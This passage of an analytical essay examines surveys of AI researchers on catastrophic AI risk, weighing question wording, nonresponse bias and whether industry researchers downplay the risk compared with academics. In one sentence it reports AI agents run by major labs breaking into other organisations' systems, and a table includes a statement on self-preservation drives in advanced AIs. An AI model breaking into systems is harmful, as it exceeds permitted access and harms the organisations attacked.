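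If the same thing happened with AI researchers, ESPAI's medians would be a poor guide to how likely they think a catastrophe is. AI Impacts replies that rounding can't explain a 5, because someone whose real guess is one in a million and who feels obliged to enter a whole percentage would enter 0 or 1. Many respondents also gave 10%, 20% or 50%, and these can't all be failed attempts to write a tiny number. Grace knows of only one case of the effect, and nobody has shown that the lower answers are the better ones.

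The point about rounding is convincing, but the percentage format could also raise the answers in another way. A person with no settled opinion may take a cue from the scale, and a scale from 0 to 100 makes 5 feel like a small number. The lightning example is also a cue, but it pushes answers down. I don't think either format reveals what these people "really" believed, and many of them probably had no number in mind until someone asked.

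The effect of question format is a bigger problem for forecasting than for testing defensiveness. If professors and students answer the same question in the same format, the format should shift both groups' answers in roughly the same way, so a difference between them may remain, though its size might change. For example, a format that divided every estimate by a million would turn 10% and 5% into 1 in 10 million and 1 in 20 million. One group's estimate would still be twice the other's, but the gap in percentage points would be close to zero.

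Comparing groups across different surveys is much riskier. Grace and colleagues list several earlier results that show why. In a 2019 survey of machine learning authors, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2%. In a 2022 forecasting study, AI experts gave a median of 3% for extinction by 2100. In a survey of language-technology researchers the same year, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Someone who took academics' views from one of these surveys and company researchers' views from another could get a gap in either direction, depending on which surveys they chose.

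Similarly worded questions can get very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a small study from March 2026, reports how an audience at Harvard answered a question adapted from ESPAI's general version. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% in ESPAI. The audience had chosen to attend, picked from ranges instead of typing a number, and answered more than two years after ESPAI's respondents. Their question also had an added remark about AI development continuing "unimpeded". Any of these differences could explain part of the gap, and the study can't separate their effects.

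### Dietterich's objection

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), declined to take part in the 2023 ESPAI after reading the questions. He gave his reasons in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He said many of the questions came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some, respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would be built, which not every researcher accepts, and he thought almost any answer to those could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the questions on extinction did not specify how extinction would happen.

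Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern, and that at least one survey should ask, though not "to the exclusion of all else". In the later FAQ, she added that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentioned extinction, even as an example. She also argued that rough guesses are informative. People had often claimed that nobody working in AI worries about existential risk, and the answers show this is false.

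Dietterich is right about the assumption, but it affects the results less than he suggests. A person who thinks there is a 50% chance that high-level machine intelligence will ever exist, and a 10% chance of disaster if it does, should answer 10% to the overall-impact question, which assumes it will exist, although their actual estimate is 5%. But the three extinction questions contain no such assumption, and the answers to them were as high or higher. A critic could still say that respondents, after many questions about superhuman machines, were still assuming such machines would exist when they reached the extinction question at the end. AI Impacts could test this by putting the extinction question first for some respondents.

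Because the answers may not reflect careful analysis, 5% should not be treated as a measurement of the danger. AI Impacts also recommends treating the figures as rough estimates. But to test the defensiveness hypothesis, we need to know what researchers believe and whether their interests affect it, and hasty guesses are enough for that. They may even be more useful than careful ones, since Kunda's work suggests that wishes influence beliefs more when the evidence constrains them less.

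O'Donovan and colleagues object instead that asking experts for a probability hides the diversity and uncertainty within the field and leaves no room for other ways of describing risk. I find the first objection hard to reconcile with the results, which varied widely, with the middle half of the answers to the general extinction question spanning 19 percentage points. The second is fair, because respondents can use a text box, but not a probability, to say that they think the question is confused or that they care far more about something else.

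### Important, but not more valuable to work on

ESPAI also provides evidence on whether researchers who accept a danger think anyone should act on it. AI Impacts gave some respondents a summary of Russell's argument that a highly capable AI system may do exactly what it is asked and still not give people what they wanted. This is one way to describe the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. In 2023, 41% called it a very important problem and another 13% put it among the most important in the field. But respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

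Rating AI risk as highly important but giving it only ordinary priority looks like the weapons scientist's reassuring story. We should expect this pattern if defensiveness affects what people think they ought to do more than what they think is true.

A more ordinary explanation is that the value of working on a problem depends on how much progress the work will bring as well as on how important the problem is. In the same set of questions, 57% said that Russell's problem was harder or much harder than other problems in AI. Suppose, with invented figures, that solving alignment is worth 100 points and a year of one person's work brings the solution 0.1% closer, while solving a smaller problem is worth 20 points and a year's work brings it 1% closer. The year's work is then worth 0.1 points on alignment and 0.2 points on the smaller problem. The word "today" also matters, because someone who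 expected superhuman machines around 2047 could reasonably have thought in 2023 that the useful work would come later, when researchers could study systems more like the dangerous ones.

Specialisation probably adds to this. Most people think their own subject is worth working on. A vision researcher who rates vision highly will rate alignment lower by comparison, just as they would robotics or speech recognition. That is a bias, and perhaps a self-serving one, but it doesn't come from a fear of having built something terrible.

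A different ESPAI question counts against defensiveness. In 2023, 70% of respondents said that society should prioritise AI safety research more than it does, up from 49% in 2016. People protecting their interests should resist this idea, because money for safety research might otherwise go to their own work. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because a defensive researcher could agree that "society" should do more without committing to do any of it. AI Impacts also defined safety research broadly enough to include making algorithms easier to interpret.

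I think the gap between importance and priority is poor evidence of a motive, since difficulty and timing would produce it anyway. We would have better evidence if researchers showed a larger gap for alignment than for an equally hard and important problem that doesn't reflect badly on their work, such as cutting the energy AI uses for a given task. AI Impacts asked these questions only about Russell's problem, so we have nothing to compare it with.

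### Surveys since 2023

AI Impacts ran ESPAI again in 2024. Grace described the results as "coming soon" in the FAQ that AI Impacts published on 31 October 2025, but its blog still listed none in January 2026. The best-known probabilities therefore come from October 2023, and they are old for such a fast-moving field.

O'Donovan and colleagues summarise three other surveys that came out in 2025. In the AAAI's survey of 475 people, 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing artificial general intelligence directly. The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts and found them more optimistic about AI than the American public, although both groups wanted more regulation. Bao and colleagues surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and sorted them by how much risk and benefit they saw. The largest group, 40.9%, saw a lot of both, compared with 21.2% of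 the public.

None of these gives a probability of catastrophe that can be compared with the 2023 figures, but the result from Bao and colleagues helps explain ESPAI's results. In 2023, 68% of ESPAI's respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, yet 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. A survey that asked only whether AI will be good or bad on balance would count all of these optimists as unworried.

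The newest result suggests that concern has grown. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. Three years earlier, only 35% of ESPAI respondents had preferred slower progress. An increase would not be surprising. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) recounts that, in the preceding months, AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had broken into other organisations' systems, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slower pace.

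But the 35% and "more than half" figures come from different questions, so the gap between them doesn't establish a trend. AI Impacts asked which rate of global AI progress would make people feel most optimistic about humanity's future, and did not offer stopping as an answer. A person might be happy with fast progress in general and still want a halt at the frontier. American opinion polls show how unreliable such comparisons are. In the five national polls from 2026 that Hendrix collected, the share of adults who said AI was moving too fast or should slow down ranged from 55% to 77%, and each pollster worded the question differently.

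### A measure for comparing groups

The defensiveness hypothesis is that researchers underrate the risk, so a stated probability is the closest measure of what it predicts. The top-worry question is a poor substitute because two groups could think catastrophe equally likely, yet one could name it less often if its members were more worried about losing their jobs. Existential risk also accounts for only about 126 of the 3,718 UCL answers. If the people who gave those 126 answers were spread across employers like the rest of the sample, only about 29 of them worked outside universities.

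Comparing only medians would be a mistake, because people tend to answer in round numbers and the median can stay the same while many answers change. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of ESPAI respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad overall impact fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%, but the median stayed at 5%. A difference of that size between company researchers and academics would be important, and comparing only medians would miss it. The share giving at least 10% is more informative, as long as both groups answered the same version of the question.

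Probabilities also don't measure researchers' attitudes to other people's concerns, which people who complain of dismissal seem to have noticed. In 2023 AI Impacts asked 671 respondents how far "people's concerns about future risks from AI" come from misunderstanding AI research. Some 44% said "to a large extent" and 11% said "almost entirely". So more than half attributed other people's concerns largely to misunderstanding, in a survey where the typical respondent gave at least a 5% chance of something like extinction. They may have been thinking of members of the public who fear that chatbots are conscious, in which case their answers weren't defensive. But a researcher who privately says 5% and publicly dismisses the subject would look dismissive to Russell and concerned to AI Impacts, and both would be right.

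## Checking who answered the surveys

ESPAI went to about 20,000 researchers, and 2,778 responded. If their opinions differ from those of the researchers who didn't respond, the results have non-response bias, which inviting more people would not fix.

Nonresponse is a particular problem for the defensiveness hypothesis, because the people it describes may be the ones who decline to answer. The women in Kunda's caffeine experiment read the article before judging it, but a researcher who would rather not think about AI risk can delete the survey invitation. A survey might find little defensiveness because the defensive researchers didn't respond. Some would still respond, since someone with an objection ready may be happy to enter a probability of zero.

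ESPAI's answers alone rule out very little. About 1,030 respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad overall impact. If every researcher who received the email and didn't answer would have given less, the true share is about 6%. If they would all have given 10% or more, it is about 91%. The error in the published figure is

error = share who did not answer × (concern among respondents − concern among non-respondents)

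If 85% of the people surveyed don't answer, a difference of 10 percentage points between respondents and non-respondents would put the result off by 8.5 points, compared with 5 points if half don't answer. A low response rate therefore leaves more room for bias, but there is no bias if the two groups think alike.

### Response rates

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6% for the UCL survey, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire (7,595 of the 99,516 people invited). Only 5,318 people (5.3%) finished it. The published results use only the 4,260 completed questionnaires (4.3%) from people who had clicked "yes" on the consent form.

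| Stage | ESPAI 2023 | Share of emails | UCL 2024 | Share of emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emailed | 20,066 | 100% | 99,516 | 100% |
| Opened or started the survey | 3,270 | 16.3% | 7,595 | 7.6% |
| Finished | 2,650 | 13.2% | 5,318 | 5.3% |
| Counted as responses | 2,778 | 13.8% | 4,260 | 4.3% |

ESPAI's published response rate is 15% because AI Impacts left out 1,607 addresses where the email bounced or failed. It also counted anyone who answered at least one question, so ESPAI has more responses than finished surveys. The rates in the table are based on all emails sent because the UCL team gives no figure for failed ones. On this basis, ESPAI's rate was about three times the UCL survey's.

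Grace and colleagues defend the 15% response rate as normal. They cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was around 10%. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that some leading medical journals ask for more than 60%. The critic is right that a normal rate doesn't rule out bias, because other large surveys may be biased too. The response rate matters if non-respondents think differently from respondents, and AI Impacts made some effort to find out whether they do.

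### Who was missing from ESPAI

The team drew random samples of 369 people who had responded and 589 who hadn't. It then used public information to make its best guess at each person's gender, region, citation count, PhD start year, and sector (industry or academia).

Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, which was the largest difference. Women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

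In the January 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues compared all four groups with the average response rate. The published version keeps the numbers but describes the first two figures, for industry and women, as comparisons with non-respondents. This makes little difference to the estimated response rates. If 100 in every 1,000 non-respondents worked in industry, then 61 in every 1,000 respondents did, as did about 94 in every 1,000 people invited. Industry researchers were then about 65% as likely to respond as the average, and women about 70%. The response rate for industry would be roughly 10%, compared with the average of 15%.

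The figure for women is also uncertain. Only around one in ten people in the samples were women, so the team was comparing roughly 25 women with 60, and the shortfall might be due to chance.

Having few industry respondents makes the estimate for industry less precise, but it is still right on average if those respondents are typical of industry. The comparison with academia is distorted only if industry researchers' views on AI risk affected whether they answered. Counts of employers and citations can't show whether that happened, because two professors of the same age with the same number of citations may have opposite views on AI risk.

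The check is more useful for the overall result. Most of the traits had no statistically significant association with respondents' views on the outcome of high-level machine intelligence, so underrepresenting people with a given trait would change the total little. Women expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but there were too few of them to affect the total much. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia gave a median of 10% on the extinction questions, compared with 5% for those who took theirs in Europe and North America. If researchers in Asia were less likely to answer, ESPAI probably understated concern slightly.

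### Keeping opinion out of the decision to answer

AI Impacts tried to keep researchers' views from affecting whether they responded. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. The team wrote to each researcher individually, announced the survey in advance and sent at least four reminders.

AI Impacts also offered everyone $50 to take the survey, because in a pilot, a group offered that amount responded at a substantially higher rate than a group offered nothing. The survey took a median of about 16 minutes, so the payment worked out at nearly $190 an hour. Payment attracts people with no interest in the subject, whom an unpaid survey tends to miss. But $50 means less to someone on a technology company's salary than to a doctoral student, which may partly explain why industry researchers responded less often.

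The invitation did contain some clues, since it named some of the team and their institutions and linked to earlier surveys. To see whether names mattered, Katja Grace tried different logos and affiliations in 2022, including those of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for warning about AI. She says in AI Impacts' FAQ that invitations got response rates of 8–9% before reminders, whichever logo they carried. This wasn't a controlled experiment, because she also changed other parts of the invitation. She points out that the median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was already 5% in 2016, when hardly anyone had heard of AI Impacts.

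About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. Grace calculated a worst case in which the least concerned 5% dropped out and another 5% skipped the extinction question, and the median answer to that question was still 5%.

Her worst case leaves out 492 people who opened the survey and answered nothing. They could see at most the first three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Most were probably busy. But if all 492 would have given an extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance, the share giving at least 5% would fall from 58% to about 49%, and the median would drop below 5%. This is very unlikely, but the low drop-out rate doesn't rule it out.

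At least one person, Dietterich, refused because of his opinions, and he explained his refusal to Scientific American. He had read the questions first, so the vague invitation did not keep his opinions from affecting his decision. A person can object to a loaded question without being defensive. Still, if people who dislike questions about extinction decline the survey, it will probably lose more sceptics than worriers.

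In 2024 Grace gave people who didn't want to take part a link where they could say why. Only 12 replied, and two of them wanted to prevent what they expected the research to lead to, such as campaigns to slow AI down. Grace suggests that perhaps 10% of non-respondents have reasons of this kind, and that the effect would be small. If all of these people would give an extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance, and everyone else thinks like the respondents, the share giving at least 5% would fall from 58% to 53% and the median would stay at 5%. The effect would then be small, as she suggests. But if two in twelve non-respondents have such reasons, as in the replies, just under 50% would give at least a 5% chance, and the median would fall below 5%. Twelve replies are too few to tell which of these estimates is closer to the truth.

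### People who had thought little about the subject

AI Impacts has a better argument against the suspicion that worried people were more likely to take the survey. It asked respondents how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The options ran from "very little" (for example, "I can't remember thinking about this") to "a great deal". Only 10.3% chose "a great deal", which puts a rough upper limit on the share of respondents who work on AI safety.

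Grace then looked only at people who had answered "very little" or "a little", meaning the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median probability for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. Someone who has barely thought about AI risk is unlikely to have spent 15 minutes on a survey because of it, and probably wouldn't have recognised the organisers. Campaigners therefore can't be responsible for the 5%.

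This check removes people who may have been too keen to answer, but it can't account for people who didn't respond. Someone can dismiss talk of extinction as science fiction without having thought much about it. If such people were more likely to ignore the survey, the median among respondents who had thought little about the subject is also too high.

It is also hard to tell how much thought a defensive researcher would report giving the subject. One who has built up a set of objections would report a lot, but one who avoids the subject, as Bengio says he did, might truthfully report very little and so fall in the group Grace used as her neutral comparison. That group's median of 5% suggests that avoiding the subject doesn't usually lead people to put the risk at zero, but the survey can't separate avoidance from ordinary lack of interest.

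The groups may also differ despite their equal medians, and respondents who had thought more about the subject did give somewhat higher estimates. Grace's check combines respondents from all employers, so it doesn't show whether worried people were over-represented in industry but not in academia. AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers, so anyone could repeat the check for industry respondents alone.

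### How a gap could disappear

A survey could miss a real difference between industry and academia if concern about AI risk raises response rates more in industry. Suppose, with invented figures, that 25% of industry researchers and 40% of academics are concerned about catastrophic risk. If concerned researchers in industry respond at twice the rate of their colleagues, and concern doesn't affect response rates in academia, the survey would find 40% concerned in both groups.

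| | Industry | Academia |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Concerned | 250 | 400 |
| Concerned people who respond | 40 (16%) | 60 (15%) |
| Other people who respond | 60 (8%) | 90 (15%) |
| Concerned share of respondents | 40% | 40% |

The true gap is 15 points, and the survey finds none. The overall response rates of 10% and 15% are close to what AI Impacts found for industry researchers and for its whole sample, so nothing in those rates would reveal the problem. In general, if a share *c* of a group is concerned and concerned people respond at *k* times the rate of the others, the survey will show a concerned share of

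*kc* / (*kc* + 1 − *c*)

The gap disappears only because concerned people in industry respond at twice the rate of others (*k* = 2), while those in academia respond at the same rate as others (*k* = 1). If *k* were 2 in both groups, the survey would show 40% concerned in industry and 57% in academia, a slightly larger gap than the real one.

Such a difference could arise if $50 matters less to company researchers, because interest in the subject may then have more influence on which of them respond. The defensiveness hypothesis also predicts that unconcerned company researchers will be the most reluctant to answer, if they can tell what the survey is about.

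Most invitees probably couldn't tell that the survey would ask about AI risk. The invitation was about progress in AI, so people's views on catastrophe had only an indirect connection with whether they accepted. In a forum discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that a threefold difference in response rates between worried and unworried researchers was implausible, and that even a twofold one would surprise him. If an opinion so loosely related to the invitation could double the response rate, many other opinions and traits should be able to do the same, but a single decision can't depend heavily on all of them. The largest differences AI Impacts measured were around 1.5-fold, for employer and seniority, which affect how busy people are and how much they want the $50 payment.

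Christiano's argument is convincing against a twofold effect confined to industry, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. If concerned industry researchers responded at 1.5 times the rate of their colleagues, the survey in the example would show concern among 33% of respondents in industry and 40% in academia. More than half of the real gap would be missing, and in a survey with few industry respondents, the remaining 7 points might look like chance.

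A 1.5-fold effect across the whole sample would also lower ESPAI's best-known number, the median probability that respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome. Since 58% of respondents put that probability at 5% or more, the true median would be below 5% if concerned people responded at more than about 1.4 times the rate of the others. The finding that many researchers are worried is much harder to overturn. The share giving at least a 10% chance would fall from 38% to 29% with a 1.5-fold effect, and to 17% with a threefold effect.

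The UCL survey is more vulnerable to self-selection, and O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that some is likely. They didn't pay respondents, so interest in the subject probably had more influence on who answered. About 30% of the people who started the survey didn't finish, compared with 19% of those who opened ESPAI. They also don't report comparing respondents with non-respondents. A twofold effect is more plausible here, so if university and company researchers give similar answers, that is weaker evidence that the two groups think alike than it would be in ESPAI.

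## Comparing academic and industry researchers

If salaries make researchers play down the risk, industry researchers should rate AI catastrophe as less likely than academics do. The two groups gave similar answers in the surveys that report them separately. But three of the five surveys had too few industry respondents to reliably detect a moderate difference, and ESPAI reports only medians for the two groups, which could hide such a difference.

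### The two largest surveys

In ESPAI, academics and industry researchers both gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Grace and colleagues also published each group's medians on the question about the long-run impact of high-level machine intelligence.

| Outcome for humanity | Industry median | Academic median |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 12.75% | 10% |
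| On balance good | 30% | 25% |
| Neutral | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 15% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 5% |

Industry researchers look slightly more hopeful than academics but no less afraid. The medians can show both because, although each person's five answers had to add up to 100%, the medians of those answers don't. They add up to 82.75% for industry and 75% for academia.

Unlike the medians, each group's means must add up to 100%, so if industry's means for the two good outcomes are also higher, its means for the other three must be lower by the same total. The reduction could be entirely in "neutral", or partly in "extremely bad", where the median could stay at 5% even if many answers around it changed. Comparing the groups' means in the anonymised answers would show whether there is a difference and where it comes from.

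The equal medians count against a crude version of the hypothesis, in which most researchers at companies dismiss extinction as fantasy. At least half of the industry researchers who answered gave it a 5% chance or more, although unconcerned ones may have been less likely to respond.

The UCL survey also found little difference on existential risk. Karanam writes that the 3% of researchers who named it as their top worry "remained consistent between researchers from academia and industry". But so few people named it that the survey could reliably detect only a fairly large difference. About 23% of the sample worked in companies or government, which suggests they gave about 855 of the 3,718 answers. If the true figures were 3.6% in universities and 2.6% elsewhere, a survey of this size would miss the difference about seven times in ten.

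O'Donovan and colleagues did find differences on other questions. Company researchers were more likely than university researchers to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. They were also more likely to name hype as their top worry (7% versus 4%) and somewhat more likely to name jobs (9% versus 7%). Hardly any named the environment, compared with 2% of university researchers.

The result on public worry is closest to what people mean when they complain of dismissal. The hype result may be related. The team's sample answer for that category includes a complaint about people who "see it as an evil in and of itself", so some of the company researchers who named hype may have been objecting to exaggerated fears rather than to companies' promises.

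The environment result also fits the hypothesis, since companies run the data centres that use the energy. But only about 48 people in the whole survey named the environment. If both groups had named it at the same rate, about 11 of those people would have worked outside universities, so the difference depends on a few answers. The jobs result is evidence against the hypothesis, because company researchers were more likely to name a harm that their employers' products may cause.

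Some of these differences could be due to chance. The team sorted answers into 51 categories and counted a difference as significant if chance would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. Testing all 51 by employer would produce two or three false positives on average. The published p-value for hype is 0.00002, well below the 5% threshold, but the same value appears for the environment and for an unrelated comparison about privacy, which may be a copying error. Recalculating from the rounded percentages gives a p-value closer to 0.001 for hype, so that difference is probably real.

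A question about training data tests the money motive more directly than any question about extinction, because AI companies would save a lot of money if they could use any text or image they found online. Yet 43% of industry researchers said companies should need the creator's explicit permission, compared with 47% of academics, a difference O'Donovan and colleagues did not find significant. If salaries strongly affected how industry researchers answer surveys, the gap would probably be larger.

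### Field's survey of 111 experts

Field came closest to asking whether people dismiss the risk. He emailed a survey to about 1,090 people and received 111 responses. Most of those he invited had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. He also invited about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of his LinkedIn contacts, and fellows of the AI safety programme where he was working.

Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field took the statements from common objections in 42 interviews with AI experts by the researcher Vael Gates. Field defined AGI as AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research. The table shows respondents' answers before they read one of Field's short passages.

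| Statement | Academics | Industry | Gap | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 3.18 | 2.93 | −0.25 | 0.39 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that we should care about | 3.29 | 3.21 | −0.08 | 0.35 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 2.40 | 2.29 | −0.11 | 0.35 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 3.09 | 3.50 | +0.41 | 0.32 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 3.27 | 3.57 | +0.30 | 0.36 |
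| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 2.93 | 2.71 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.35 | 3.36 | +0.01 | 0.31 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.29 | 1.86 | −0.43 | 0.35 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 3.95 | 3.71 | −0.24 | 0.34 |

Industry researchers agreed more than academics that catastrophic risks are overstated, as the hypothesis predicts. Safety researchers averaged only 1.57 on this statement.

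The standard errors, which show how much each gap would typically vary by chance, depend on the size of the groups. Field gives percentages rather than group sizes, so the sizes have to be inferred: 66.3% academics, 16.3% industry, 9.3% safety researchers and 8.1% others. These percentages don't fit 111 people, but they fit 86 exactly, as 57, 14, 8 and 7. The means fit almost the same sizes, so the inference is fairly safe. Every industry mean is a whole number divided by 14, while the academic means fit 55 people and the safety means fit 7, perhaps because a few people skipped these questions.

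Answers to the statement about overstated risks had a standard deviation of 1.19, so the standard error of the gap is

1.19 × √(1/14 + 1/57) ≈ 0.36

Using 55 academics instead of 57 gives the same result. The gap of 0.30 is smaller than its standard error. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.4 to +1.0, so the data are consistent with industry researchers being anywhere from somewhat less dismissive than academics to a full point more dismissive. With 14 industry respondents, one person switching from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" would move the industry average by 0.29, almost the whole gap.

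A survey has an 80% chance of producing a statistically significant result when the true gap is about 2.8 standard errors. In Field's survey, that is 1.0 point, or a quarter of the scale's range. If the true gap were 0.30 points, a survey like Field's would detect it only about 13% of the time. Detecting it reliably would take about 250 people in each group.

The other statements show no consistent pattern either. Industry researchers gave the less worried answer on whether AIs will be mere tools and on whether technical researchers should be concerned. But they were less likely to think that AGI is too far off to worry about or that we can always turn a bad AI off. The largest gap in the table is on whether safety work wastes time. Industry researchers complained of this less than academics did, which counts against the hypothesis, because people whose employers profit from fast progress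 should be the first to complain. But none of the nine gaps reaches 1.5 standard errors, so this one deserves no more weight than the gap on overstated risks.

### Two surveys from before ChatGPT

In autumn 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 authors from two leading machine learning conferences for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Respondents rated how important it was for companies and governments to manage various problems over the next ten years, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (very). The list didn't include extinction. Its closest items were making AI systems safe and aligned with human values, and preventing critical failures such as a power cut lasting several days. Academics rated the first 2.36 and the second 2.57, while industry researchers rated them 2.38 and 2.53.

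The two groups also gave almost the same answer when the team asked how much priority AI safety research should have. After the team adjusted for gender, region and familiarity with the subject, the estimated difference between the groups was less than 0.01 on a five-point scale.

Of the 13 problems, academic and industry researchers differed most on data privacy, an issue on which critics often attack technology companies. Industry researchers rated it more important than academics did (2.71 versus 2.50). The gap is about 2.7 standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive with 13 comparisons.

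Industry researchers also had slightly less trust in technology companies to develop AI in the public interest. Their average trust in seven Western companies, including Google, OpenAI and Facebook, was 1.09 out of 3, compared with 1.20 for academics. This is at most weak evidence against defensiveness about their industry, because most of these companies would have been competitors of a given respondent's employer, and people can distrust competitors while trusting the company they work for.

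*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports the views of 327 people who had recently published in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. About 239 worked in academia and 72 in industry. This is the survey in which 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war. In discussing that result, Michael and colleagues note that women (46%) and members of underrepresented minorities (53%) were more likely to agree, but they mention no difference by employer. With samples of this size, a gap between academia and industry would probably have reached statistical significance only if it were at least about 18 percentage points.

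Academics and industry researchers differed widely on another question. Among academics, 82% agreed that private firms have too much influence over the field, compared with 58% in industry. So even a survey with only 72 people from industry can detect a strong association between where AI researchers work and their opinions. The difference does not necessarily come from bias in industry, though, because academics had lost ground to these firms and had reasons to resent it.

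### How large a gap to expect

Two studies from the early 1990s found that scientists' judgements of risk varied with who employed them. *Intuitive Toxicology* (Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic, 1992) surveyed about 170 members of the Society of Toxicology, and members of the public, on how chemicals affect health. Toxicologists in industry saw chemicals as more benign than toxicologists in universities and government did.

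In Slovic's later summary of this research, industry toxicologists had more confidence in animal tests in general than other toxicologists did, but many lost that confidence when told that the tests showed a chemical causes cancer. This is much better evidence of a motive than a difference in views between people with different employers. Someone who joined a chemical company because they already thought chemicals were safe might well see less danger in them, but that doesn't easily explain why they would trust a method until it gave an unwelcome result.

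*Politics and Scientific Expertise* (Barke and Jenkins-Smith, 1993) reports a survey of 1,011 scientists and engineers about nuclear energy and nuclear waste. Scientists in universities and in state or local government saw greater risks than business consultants and those who worked for federal organisations or private laboratories. Life scientists saw greater risks than physicists, chemists and engineers, but the differences by employer remained when Barke and Jenkins-Smith accounted for field.

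Statistical significance sets a rough minimum for the size of these effects. With 1,011 people in two equal groups, a gap of about 0.12 standard deviations is enough to reach significance. With 170 people, the gap must be about 0.30. Unequal or smaller groups need larger gaps. These figures are not estimates of the true effects, which could be bigger. Significant results from small samples also tend to overstate the true effect, because smaller estimates don't reach significance.

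The next table gives the gap that each AI survey would have had an 80% chance of detecting. The ESPAI figure assumes that one respondent in ten worked in industry. The UCL figure counts everyone outside universities as industry, which makes that survey look slightly more sensitive than it was.

| Survey and question | Industry respondents | Academic respondents | Detectable gap, in standard deviations |
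|---|---|---|---|
| Field: catastrophic risks are overstated | 14 | 55 | 0.84 |
| Zhang and colleagues: safe and aligned AI | 51 | 111 | 0.47 |
| Michael and colleagues: catastrophe as bad as nuclear war | 72 | 239 | 0.38 |
| ESPAI: extinction, general version | 132 | 1,189 | 0.26 |
| UCL survey: questions on a scale of agreement | 980 | 3,280 | 0.10 |

Any one of the three smaller surveys could easily have missed a gap of 0.30 standard deviations, the minimum for the toxicologists. Field would have had about a 17% chance of detecting it, Zhang and colleagues about 43%, and Michael and colleagues about 60%. Only the UCL survey could have been expected to detect a gap of 0.12, but the UCL team didn't ask how likely a catastrophe is. When they asked the related question of whether the public worries too much, they found a difference in the direction the hypothesis predicts.

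ESPAI probably had enough respondents to find the larger gap. On the general extinction question, 0.30 standard deviations is about 7 percentage points, so industry might have averaged 10% and academia 17%. But Grace and colleagues compared medians, which can miss a difference in means. Between 2022 and 2023, for example, the median for an extremely bad outcome didn't change, although the mean fell by 5 points. The published results therefore make a very large gap unlikely but can't rule out one like that among toxicologists.

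### Why "industry" is a poor measure of a stake in frontier AI

Barke and Jenkins-Smith's results also suggest that sector is the wrong thing to compare. State and federal scientists both work for government, but the state scientists' views were closer to those of university scientists, and the federal scientists' views were closer to those of business consultants. The federal government ran the American nuclear waste programme, while states could end up with the waste. A survey with a single "government" category would have hidden this difference.

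"Industry" is just as broad in AI. It covers people who build the largest language models and people who detect fraud for a bank, design chips or improve a retailer's delivery routes. A strict limit on training the most capable models would threaten the first group's work but hardly affect the bank's fraud team, and it might help a small company whose larger competitors had to slow down. By contrast, an industry toxicologist in 1992 probably worked for a company that made or sold chemicals.

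Grouping researchers who build frontier systems with the rest of industry can hide a strong bias. Suppose, with invented figures, that one industry respondent in ten builds frontier systems, and that defensiveness lowers their estimates of extinction risk by 10 percentage points but doesn't affect anyone else's. The industry average would then fall by only 1 point. If a tenth of respondents worked in industry and answers varied as much as they did in ESPAI, a survey would need about 46,000 responses to detect that difference reliably, more than twice the number of researchers AI Impacts emailed. Comparing frontier builders directly with other researchers would need only about 83 people in each group.

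Academics can have a stake too. Many have consulted for technology companies, hold shares in them or depend on them for grants and computing power, and many doctoral students hope to work for one. In the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues classed 80% of respondents as academic and 35% as industry, so at least 15% of all respondents, and at least three in seven of those in industry, worked in both sectors. If these people's views fall midway between the two sectors, counting them in both groups would make the measured gap about 30% smaller than the real one.

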